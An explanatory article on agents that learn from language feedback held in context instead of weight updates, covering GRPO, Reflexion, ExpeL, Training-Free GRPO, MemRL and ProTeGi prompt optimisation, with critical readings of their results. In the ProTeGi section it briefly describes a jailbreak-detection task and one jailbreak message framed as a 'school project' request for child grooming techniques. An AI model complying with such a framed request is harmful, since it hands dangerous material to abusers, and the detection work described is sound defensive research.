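# Verbal reinforcement without weight updates: agents that learn from language feedback kept in their context

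## What can change when a model's weights do not

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and on its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers, including instructions, the task, a record of what has happened so far, and notes fetched from storage. The usual way to improve a model is to train it further, which changes its weights. Verbal reinforcement methods leave the weights unchanged. They collect criticism of the model's attempts in ordinary language and put that criticism, or a new prompt based on it, into the context of later attempts. Researchers call a model frozen when its weights stay the same throughout.

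The term "verbal reinforcement" comes from Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model writes critiques of its own failures and keeps them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to any method in which feedback in language shapes an agent, including methods that use the feedback to train weights. "Reinforcement" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error, and for neural networks that learning has normally meant changing the weights. The narrower sense of the term, in which the weights are frozen, therefore raises the question of what the reinforcement changes.

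### The basic terms, on one small task

Suppose a model has to repair a short Python function that should return the median of a list of numbers. The function works for lists of odd length, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5, the average of the two middle values. The model can open the file, edit it and submit the result. A set of tests runs when it submits.

The agent here is the model together with the software that carries out its commands. The environment is what the agent acts on, in this case the file and the tests. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online tutorial, gives the standard definitions of the other terms. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ is the weights. The agent has only an observation, which is a partial description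 of the state (for example, the open file without the tests), but the convention is to write $s$ anyway.

A trajectory is the record of one attempt from start to finish, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and producing one is a rollout. After each action the environment returns a reward $r_t$, and this reward is scalar, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$. In the median task the reward is 0 until submission, then 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails, so the return is also 1 or 0. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, $J$, the average return over all the trajectories that the policy might produce. A model that repairs the function in one attempt out of four has an expected return of 0.25. (The idea that a number of this kind can express any goal at all goes by the name of the reward hypothesis.)

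### How training turns a reward into new weights

To learn from a return, an algorithm has to know whether it was good or bad by the agent's own standards. That is the job of the advantage, $A(s, a)$: how much better action $a$ is in state $s$ than the policy's average choice there. A policy-gradient method uses it to work out which way to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

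The left side is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected return fastest. On the right, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ is an average over trajectories from the current policy, $t$ counts the steps of a trajectory and $T$ is the last step. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the advantage scales it. Training then takes a small step, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. This raises the log-probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

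The advantage itself needs an estimate. One common algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict returns, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced the method, which samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares them with each other:

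$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the estimated advantage of everything in attempt $i$. If one of four attempts at the median task passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. The update makes the passing attempt more likely and the failures less likely. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. In the original experiments, with 64 attempts per question, this training raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

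If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula's advantages are all set to zero by convention. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExTra* that such a problem gives the policy no gradient. The weights therefore don't change on the hard tasks, where the model most needs help. They also don't change when every attempt succeeds.

The number also doesn't show which part of an attempt was wrong. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *ARCA* (2026) describes the same thing in REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. If an attempt opens the right file and sorts the list correctly but gets the last line wrong, every token gets an advantage of −0.58, including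 those in the correct parts. The correct parts should end up favored because they also appear in successful attempts, but this takes many samples. One remedy, which *DeepSeekMath* also tried, is to reward each step of the reasoning, which requires another model to score the steps.

### The same weights with a different context

None of this touches a frozen model, whose $\theta$ is fixed. Its behaviour depends on a second input, though, and the notation can show it:

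$$\pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid \text{state}, \text{context})$$

Suppose a model attempts the median task with an empty context and succeeds in one attempt out of four. If we add the line "for lists of even length, average the two middle values" to the context, the success rate would presumably jump, even though the weights are the same. People see this effect when they correct a chatbot. For two contexts $c$ and $c'$, the distributions $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, c)$ and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, c')$ can differ as much as two separately trained policies do.

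What makes this look like learning is a rule that rewrites the context after each attempt. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, puts the loop into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and has goals $g_t$. The function $\mathcal{R}$ retrieves relevant content from the memory $M_t$, and the frozen policy produces the action $a_t$. The environment returns feedback $o_t$ and perhaps a reward-like signal $r_t$. Then $\mathcal{U}$ writes the new memory, and can append a note or summarise, merge or delete old ones. This update produces a new $M$ instead of the new $\theta$ that weight training produces. The reward is only one input to $\mathcal{U}$, and the feedback $o_t$ can be a paragraph of prose.

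Changes of this kind are easy to undo, because deleting the note restores the old distribution over actions exactly. But a frozen model can only do what some text that fits in its context can elicit, a limit that weight training does not share. How much the model can do within that limit is an empirical question.

The notation separates state from context, but the network receives both as one long text. By convention, the state is the part from the current attempt, and the context, in this narrower sense, is the part from earlier attempts. If the stored note counts as part of the state, the policy is the same function with a different input, but if the note counts as part of the agent, the policy has changed. The mathematics permits either reading, and a fair amount of the disagreement about what these methods are comes from this choice.

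### How long a correction lasts

The methods differ in what survives once the feedback has done its work. At the shortest time scale, feedback improves a single answer and then disappears. The standard example is Self-Refine, from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. A model writes a first answer $y_0$ to an input $x$. The same model, under a different prompt, writes feedback $fb_0$ on that answer. A third prompt then asks for a revision, with the earlier drafts and comments in view:

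$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}\big(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $p_{\text{refine}}$ is the prompt that asks for a revision, and the double bars mean that the texts are joined in order. The loop runs until the feedback indicates that no more work is needed, for at most four rounds.

With the models of the time, Madaan and colleagues found that gains from refinement varied widely by task. In dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4%. In maths, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in maths to the feedback, because ChatGPT's comment on its own work was that everything looked good in 94% of the maths cases. Gains in maths rose above five points when an outside source told the model that an answer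 was wrong.

They also tested whether the wording of the feedback matters by replacing specific comments with generic ones ("improve the efficiency of the code") or with none. On a task of making programs run faster, ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs at the first try, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. Revising with generic feedback therefore achieved more than half of the modest 3.6-point gain. The gap was much wider when the task was to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, where the scores were 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. These small experiments used models that are now more than three years old, and their support for the claim that the content of feedback matters is stronger for some tasks than for others.

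Self-Refine keeps nothing once a task is finished, so the same model starts from the same place the next time it gets that task. A longer-lasting method, used in Reflexion, keeps notes across attempts at one task. After failing the median tests, the agent writes down why and begins a fresh attempt with the note in its context. A change to a prompt that serves many tasks lasts longer still. Someone runs the prompt on a batch of coding problems, a model criticises the prompt based on the failures (some researchers call this criticism a textual gradient), and a rewritten prompt replaces the old one for every later problem. From here on, verbal reinforcement without weight updates means notes that carry over between attempts and prompts that carry over between tasks. In both, the correction is still in use after the answer that prompted it, which gives at least some reason to speak of learning.

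### What a sentence carries that a pass or fail does not

The feedback can come from a person, a tool such as a test suite or compiler, or a model, possibly the one that made the attempt. Many systems combine these sources. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Reflexion separates the feedback signal, such as a compiler's error message, from the text the model then writes about that signal.

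A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. When a quarter of attempts pass, it carries about 0.8 bits on average, and when all of them fail it carries none, since the outcome was certain beforehand. GRPO's advantages also vanish in that case. A message that the function returned 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 when the test expected 2.5 identifies the failing case and the size of the error. A programmer's comment that the code doesn't handle lists of even length, and should average the two middle values, adds the cause, the remedy and when the remedy applies. That comment is useful after a single failed attempt, even with no successful attempt for comparison.

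A pass/fail bit is correct if the tests are sound, but written feedback can be specific and still wrong. A critic that misses the same errors as the model that wrote the answer will often give such feedback, as the maths results for Self-Refine suggest. Tools help, but Tayal and colleagues observe that a model can receive an accurate error trace and still misidentify the cause.

Researchers disagree about what to call this process. Some call it reinforcement learning, because an agent acts, receives an evaluation and does better next time, with stored text serving the role that weights usually play. Others say the frozen model learns nothing new, and that the gains come from in-context learning, the ordinary effect of useful information in the context, or from a guided search through more attempts.

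## How critiques are stored as memory

The most direct way to make a correction last is to write it down and show it to the model at the next attempt. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an agent that does this with its own failures. Later methods use the same loop and mostly change what the agent writes down, what it stores and what goes back into its context.

### The Reflexion loop

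Reflexion has three components. The Actor is a language model that attempts the task. The Evaluator scores the attempt. The Self-Reflection model is a language model that reads the failed attempt, its score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note about what went wrong and what to do differently. For a single task, the loop looks like this:

```
mem = []                                  # notes about this task only
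repeat up to N times:
    reset the environment to its starting state
    trajectory = Actor(task, mem)         # one complete attempt
    score = Evaluator(trajectory)         # a number, often just 0 or 1
    if score means success: stop
    note = SelfReflection(trajectory, score, mem)
    mem = the last K notes of (mem + note)
```

The memory holds at most K notes. Shinn and colleagues usually set K between one and three because the models of the time had short contexts. Once the memory is full, each new note replaces the oldest.

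The reset returns the environment to the same state before every attempt, with the same objects in the same places, so a note about where something is stays true. Many real tasks can't be reset this way. For example, an agent that has sent the wrong email can't take it back and try again with a better note.

The Evaluator outputs a scalar, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It can come from a test suite, a comparison with a known answer, a hand-written rule or another language model. This score determines whether the agent writes a reflection or stops, so the reflection supplements the reward. If the Evaluator wrongly accepts an attempt, the agent stops without writing the reflection that might have fixed the mistake.

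One published example comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the agent types commands and reads what happens. The agent is in a bedroom, and its task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt it searches the drawers, then walks to desk 1, where it sees both a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, then goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp, even though it has just seen one on desk 1. Desk 2 has no lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one and twice tries to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

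The model then writes a first-person note about its plan to find a mug and then a lamp: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It adds that the lamp was on desk 1, and that next time it will go there, find the lamp, look for the mug and examine it. On the second attempt, with this note in its context, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp, all in three commands.

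The diagnosis in that note is questionable. Looking for the mug first did no harm, since both objects were on the same desk, and the successful attempt also picks up the mug before using the lamp. The agent's mistake was walking away from the lamp. The note probably helped because it gave the right location. A note can apparently be useful even when it explains the failure incorrectly, so a later success is weak evidence that the agent understood its mistake.

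### What the 2023 experiments found

Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks, using GPT-3 as the underlying model. The Actor used ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate written thoughts with actions. ALFWorld only signals whether a task is complete, so the researchers added a rule for ending failed attempts. If the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions, the attempt ended and the agent wrote a reflection. The baseline agent had the same rule and the same resets, but wrote no reflections. Over 12 trials, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, and its reported advantage over the baseline was 22 percentage points. The baseline stopped improving between trials 6 and 7.

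That is a decent design, because both agents could retry. But the near-perfect score doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, ran Reflexion on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, and success rose from 40.3% to 54.4% over three retries. The gap is large, but they used a different model and far fewer trials, so the two results don't contradict each other.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 of these questions, the headline gain from Reflexion was 20 points, but the gain varied a lot by model. A ReAct agent that could search Wikipedia went from 39% to 51% with GPT-4, and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003. Between attempts, the experimenters told the agent whether each answer exactly matched the gold answer recorded in the dataset. The agent then retried only the questions it had got wrong, until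 it had failed three times in a row on a question. It never saw the gold answer, but it was told which of its answers were wrong, and someone with a real question usually can't provide that feedback.

The baselines also retried, but reportedly solved none of the questions they had failed the first time. This is a bit odd, since the experimenters used a setting that makes a model's answers vary between tries. There is a separate dispute about how much of the gain from such methods comes from retrying.

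Another HotpotQA experiment tested whether a written reflection helps beyond a record of the last attempt. The model received the relevant articles, so that only its reasoning mattered. One version had the full text of its most recent attempt in its context, and another had that text plus a reflection. The version with the reflection scored 8 points higher, a difference of only eight questions out of 100. This is the most direct evidence from the Reflexion experiments that a reflection adds something to the record of the attempt.

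For programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests per problem and reflected when its code failed them, keeping one reflection in memory at a time. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 scored 80.1% alone and 91.0% with Reflexion. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The difference seems to come from the quality of the tests. Solutions that passed the agent's own tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. The agent stops revising as soon as its tests pass, so if they miss an error, it submits a wrong program.

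Shinn and colleagues also took the method apart on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language:

| Version of the agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Each 8-point difference represents four problems, so these numbers are rough. They suggest that a critique can be only as reliable as the check it is based on. Without tests, the agent couldn't detect when its program was already correct, and it kept making harmful edits.

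Some of the experiments showed no benefit. StarChat-beta, a small open model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent's reflections weren't helpful, and the experimenters stopped after four trials with no real progress on 100 shopping requests. All of these models are now far out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later methods also depend on a good evaluator and a good critic.

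### From notes on one task to rules for many

Reflexion's memory starts empty for every new task. That makes sense for a note about where a lamp is, which is useless in another bedroom, but some lessons should carry over. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of agent memory, sorts memories by how far they depart from the raw record. A system can store a trajectory as it happened, a critique of one trajectory, or a rule drawn from many.

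Zhao and colleagues built ExpeL to produce such rules. The agent first works through a set of training tasks, retrying the ones it fails with Reflexion, and saves all the trajectories. GPT-4 then uses them to maintain a list of rules. At each step it receives either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or several successes on different tasks, and it can add, edit, upvote or downvote rules. A new rule starts with a count of two. Upvotes and edits add one, downvotes subtract one, and a rule is deleted when its count reaches zero. A misleading trajectory can still lead GPT-4 to add a bad rule, but GPT-4 can downvote it off the list after seeing later trajectories.

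One rule from ALFWorld was to consider what an item is and how people usually use it. The agent had previously looked for pans in drawers, in cabinets and on countertops. With the rule in its context, it went to the stove first.

In the test phase, ExpeL's agent gets one attempt at each new task, with the full list of rules and the most similar successful trajectories from training in its context. With GPT-3.5 as the Actor, this raised success on HotpotQA from 28% to 39%, and on ALFWorld from 40% to 59%. Reflexion needed three retries on the test tasks themselves to reach 40% and 54%. ExpeL also used retries, but it made them earlier, on the training tasks, which makes it more practical for an agent that gets one chance with each customer.

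Rules and stored trajectories suited different tasks. On HotpotQA, agents scored 36% with rules alone and 31% with trajectories alone. On ALFWorld, trajectories did better, with 55% against 50% for rules, presumably because household tasks depend on exact sequences of commands that an agent can copy.

When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the agent's own reflections as well as the trajectories, it wrote much worse rules, and HotpotQA success dropped from 39% to 29%, barely above the 28% of an agent with no memory. This result counts against the view that written critiques are what helps the agent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained hallucinations, which misled GPT-4. Success also depended on who wrote the rules. Rules written by GPT-3.5 gave only 32%, as did rules written by humans who had studied the agent's mistakes.

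In *METAREFLECTION*, Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) describe a system that merges the reflections from a small batch of failed tasks into a general list of instructions. It then tests the new list on that batch and on a few randomly chosen validation tasks, and goes back to the old list if the new one does worse. In one case, the list included advice to add a person's profession when searching for them. After failures on questions about films, the system could broaden this to adding identifying details to any search. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a rule may become too vague for a weaker model to apply, which is one reason for testing each new list. Their method improved accuracy by 4% to 17% over GPT-4 alone, depending on the dataset.

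### Writing lessons by comparing attempts

ExpeL learns partly from the contrast between a failure and a success. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) centres its method on that contrast. The method's structure comes from GRPO, a weight-training algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of its group. Training-Free GRPO keeps the groups and the rewards but replaces the numerical advantage with a model's written explanation of why some attempts did better than others.

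Take the median function again, with four attempts of which one passes the tests. An update in Training-Free GRPO goes as follows:

1. The model makes the four attempts with an experience library in its context. The library is a list of short lessons, and is empty at the start.
2. A reward function scores each attempt. If all the scores are equal, the method skips this task.
3. The model summarises each attempt step by step. In the published prompts for maths, it sees whether the attempt was right and what the correct answer is, and has to explain any errors and detours.
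4. The model reads the four summaries together with the current library, explains why one attempt succeeded and the others failed, and proposes a lesson. Here it might be that code which uses the middle of a list needs a separate case for even lengths.
5. After doing this for every task in the batch, the model turns the proposals into edits. It can add a lesson, delete one, modify one or leave the library as it is.

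The next batch runs with the edited library. For maths, each lesson had to be at most 32 words long and about strategy instead of particular calculations. One lesson was to check, in geometry problems with intersections, that a solution lies on the line segment and not on its extension.

Like GRPO, the method learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. This weakness is a design choice, since an agent can write a critique from a single failure, as Reflexion does.

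Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion weights, work through 100 maths problems three times, making a group of five attempts at each problem on each pass. The learning cost about $18. They tested the agent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with 32 runs per problem. When the agent could run code, its score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems. On WebWalkerQA, a test of web searching, a library learned from 100 search tasks raised the score from 63.2% to 67.8%. The gains are real but small. A year of AIME has 30 problems, so the 2024 improvement is less than one extra problem per run.

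The main comparison is with ReTool, a system whose weights were trained at a cost of around $10,000. It scored 67.0% and 49.3% on the same two sets of problems. But ReTool uses a model with 32 billion weights, and DeepSeek already scored well above it before learning any lessons, so most of the gap comes from DeepSeek's larger size. With Qwen3-32B, which is the same size as ReTool's model, Training-Free GRPO raised the 2024 score from 29.1% to 33.5%.

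Comparisons with weakened versions of the same method are more informative. Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek write the same number of lessons without attempting any problems first, and these lessons didn't improve on the baseline (79.8% and 67.3%). So the gain doesn't come just from having sensible advice in the prompt. They also tried groups of one, where the model can only reflect on a single attempt, and this lost most of the gain (80.4% and 69.3%). For this model and these problems, the contrast between attempts seems to matter more than reflection itself.

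They also report that the method made a weaker model, QwQ-32B, worse at web searching, lowering its score from 27.5% to 25.5%, and suggest that the method may need a capable model to work. This may be true, but the test had only 51 questions, so the drop amounts to one question.

### Choosing which memories to retrieve

Training-Free GRPO ended up with 48 lessons for maths, few enough to put in every prompt. A memory that grows with every task soon becomes too large for that. Unlimited growth also made agents worse in studies cited by Luo and colleagues, because errors in old memories spread to new ones.

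Agents usually retrieve memories by similarity. An embedding model turns the current task and each stored memory into a list of numbers, and the system picks the memories whose numbers are closest to the task's. In ExpeL's ALFWorld tests, retrieving similar trajectories gave 59% success, compared with 42.5% for randomly chosen ones. But similar tasks can need different solutions, and a memory's similarity score stays the same even if the memory has repeatedly led the agent to make mistakes.

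Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, therefore store an estimate of usefulness with each memory. An entry has three parts: the task it came from, a model-written summary of the attempt, and a number $Q$. Retrieval has two phases. First the system collects the memories that are similar enough to the current task. Then it ranks these candidates by

$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\hat{Q}$$

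where $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ is the similarity and $\hat{Q}$ the usefulness, both rescaled so that they are comparable. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which means similarity only, to 1, which means usefulness only. The best value in their tests was 0.5. The highest-ranked memories go into the context, the agent attempts the task, and the reward $r$ updates each of the memories it used:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

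Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate moves. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a memory starts with a $Q$ of 0.5. A success ($r = 1$) raises the value to 0.6, and a failure on the next attempt ($r = 0$) lowers it to 0.48. Over many attempts, the value settles around the average reward the agent gets when this memory is in its context.

The rule is standard in reinforcement learning, but here it is applied to memory entries instead of weights. If three memories were in the context and the attempt succeeded, all three get credit, including any that the agent ignored. Zhang and colleagues list this among the limitations. GRPO has the same problem because it credits every token in a successful attempt.

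They tested the method on coding, operating-system commands, databases, ALFWorld and the exam questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with ten passes through each set of tasks. The average share of tasks that each method solved at least once was:

| Method | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Retrieval by similarity | 69.9% |
| Ten independent attempts, no memory | 74.3% |
| MemRL restricted to notes from the same task | 76.1% |
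| MemP, the strongest rival memory system | 76.0% |
| MemRL | 79.8% |

Plain similarity retrieval did worse on this measure than ten tries without memory, probably because an agent that sees the same examples on every pass keeps making the same attempt. The version with only notes from the same task, which resembles Reflexion, did only about two points better than retrying without memory.

Sharing memories across tasks helps when the tasks have something in common. It raised scores by 9 points on operating-system tasks and 5 on ALFWorld, but it didn't help on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions have little to do with each other (60.6% with sharing, 61.0% without).

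Zhang and colleagues also found that about 12% of the memories in the top value range came from failed attempts, often near misses with a reusable lesson. A system that stored only its successes would have discarded these memories.

### How much the feedback has to contain

All of these methods need some signal that an attempt failed, and several get much more information than that. In Training-Free GRPO, the model that writes the lessons normally sees the correct answers. When Cai and colleagues withheld the answers, the model had to judge for itself which attempts were better. The gain on the 2025 AIME problems shrank from 5.4 points to 1.0, and the gain on the 2024 problems shrank from 2.7 to 0.7.

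*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared different amounts of feedback more directly, using a benchmark of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents and makes changes to a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The agent, running on Mistral Large, attempted each task four times under three conditions, all of which let it search the policy documents.

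In the first condition, the agent had no memory and started each attempt from scratch. In the second, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote a note. After a success, it wrote a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". After a failure, it could only write a warning of the form "WHEN this situation do NOT take this action", because it could not know the right action. In the third condition, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and turned that into a WHEN–THEN rule. It could search its notes during later attempts.

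| Condition | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Solved out of the 84 that the no-memory agent never solved | Chance of repeating a success on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 | 0 | not comparable |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 | 5 | 88% |
| Verdict and correct actions | 17.0% | 32 | 22 | 65% |

The verdict alone added 3.9 points to the success rate (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), and the correct actions added another 6.7 (2.3 to 11.1). This is about what one would expect, because a note that warns against one wrong action still leaves many others to try in a bank with 700 policy documents. A note that gives the correct sequence of actions ends the search.

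The last column shows the opposite pattern, with the agent retaining its successes better when it had found the solutions itself. Those tasks may have been easier for it to begin with, while the corrections also produced successes on tasks at the edge of its ability. The interval for the difference runs from 2 to 47 points, so the estimate may be too imprecise to interpret further.

Tablan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. Success per attempt rose from 24.8% with no memory to 39.7% with full corrections, so the memory didn't only help the weaker model. They left out the verdict-only condition to save money.

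One objection is that the agent simply stored the answers. It met the same 97 tasks four times, and after a failure it had to copy the correct actions into its note word for word. The software rejected any note that left out a critical detail. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They add that the notes also help other models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with notes accumulated by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% with its own. But stored answers would also help other models, so this second argument is weak evidence against the objection.

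The agent tried every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round its memory held notes on dozens of other tasks. If the agent had learned something general about the bank from these notes, it should have started to do better. In that round it solved 6 of the 97 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections, and Tablan and colleagues treat these results as statistically indistinguishable. They attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own decisive rule. That may well be right, but it means the gains here are in situations the agent has already met, with no evidence of improvement on new ones.

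Other reasons for caution are that the experimenters work for the company that makes the memory system, that they ran each condition only once, and that the feedback was always correct. The corrections were also more like worked answers than criticism, so the extra 6.7 points can't be attributed to an explanation of what went wrong.

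## How critiques are used to rewrite prompts

In the bank experiment, the agent's notes helped with tasks it had already seen. A correction written into the prompt can also help with new tasks, because the model reads the prompt before every task. Methods that rewrite prompts this way use scores on labelled examples to choose which version to keep.

### One step of the textual-gradient loop

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the textual gradient in a method called ProTeGi. The method needs an initial prompt, examples with correct answers, and a model that returns text. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works with commercial models.

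Suppose a software company wants to separate complaints from other messages, and starts with the prompt "Is this message a complaint? Answer Yes or No." One step of ProTeGi goes like this:

1. Run the prompt on a small batch of examples and collect the wrong answers.
2. Show a model the prompt and some of the errors, and ask for reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Each reason is a textual gradient.
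3. Show a model the prompt, the errors and one of the reasons, and ask for an improved prompt.
4. Ask a model to paraphrase the new prompts, which gives some extra candidates.
5. Score the candidates on labelled examples and keep the best few for the next step.

Here the criticism might be that the prompt doesn't say that a complaint can be sarcastic or a plain statement of fact. This criticism could lead to two different rewrites. Prompt A asks whether the writer reports an unsolved problem, and adds that sarcasm and plain statements count. Prompt B asks whether the message mentions any problem.

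| Message | Correct answer | Original prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app crashes whenever I open it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Great, another update that deletes my settings. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| I have now waited nine days for a reply. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| How do I change my password? | No | No | No | No |
| Thanks for fixing the login problem so quickly. | No | No | No | Yes |
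| **Score** | | **60%** | **100%** | **80%** |

Both rewrites address the same criticism, which doesn't show that prompt B goes too far. The prompts have to be scored to find that out. Five examples are far too few for this, especially when the editing model was just given two of them, so ProTeGi scores its candidates on further random samples of the training data.

In the actual experiments, a batch had 64 examples. The model saw errors in groups of four and wrote four criticisms per group, with one rewrite per criticism and two paraphrases per rewrite. Pryzant and colleagues then sampled eight of the new prompts for each parent, kept the best four overall, and ran the process for six steps. Keeping several candidates alive like this is called beam search. It helped a bit: with the same budget, a version that followed a single line of prompts scored 0.82 instead of 0.85 on one task. (The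 measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

Scoring every candidate on every example would be expensive, so the method treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. In the version that worked best, the next evaluation goes to the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

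where $Q_t(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples it has had, $t$ counts the rounds and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. A prompt with few evaluations gets a large bonus, so bad luck on two or three examples doesn't eliminate it. With 25 evaluations per prompt, this rule reached 0.83 on the same task, and spreading the evaluations evenly reached 0.77.

### What the criticism added in ProTeGi

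Pryzant and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks: detecting hate speech, false political statements, sarcasm in Arabic, and attempts to jailbreak a chatbot (get it to break its own rules). On average, the final prompts beat the initial ones by 15.3%. This figure slightly overstates the gain a user could expect, because they report the highest test score among the final candidates, and a user would have to pick one without seeing the test answers.

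A better comparison is with a search that paraphrases prompts without criticism and keeps the best. ProTeGi beat this search by only 3.9% on average. In a larger run, with 12 trials per task and a small scoring budget, ProTeGi's accuracy was 81% against the search's 76% on jailbreaks, 64% against 62% on political statements, and one point higher on the other two tasks. So the criticism seems to have helped, but paraphrasing and selection alone delivered most of the improvement.

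Some of the criticisms were also bad. In one case, the prompt asked the model to detect jailbreak attempts, and the model missed a message that asked for child grooming techniques "for my school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks. The rewritten prompt then asked whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. The method should discard a rewrite like this after scoring it on other examples. Even so, test scores peaked after about three steps on all four tasks, and Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the process can begin to overfit to quirks of the training examples.

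Later variants changed the critic's input. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), a direct extension of ProTeGi, also draws criticisms from correct answers and keeps a history of earlier criticisms.

*Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) splits a prompt into fixed parts and collects separate criticism for each, so that criticism of one part doesn't lead to a rewrite of the others.

### Passing criticism back through several model calls

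ProTeGi improves one prompt whose output someone can check directly. Many systems chain several model calls, and the call that causes an error may come long before the one that produces the wrong answer. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended textual gradients to such systems by copying the structure of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks.

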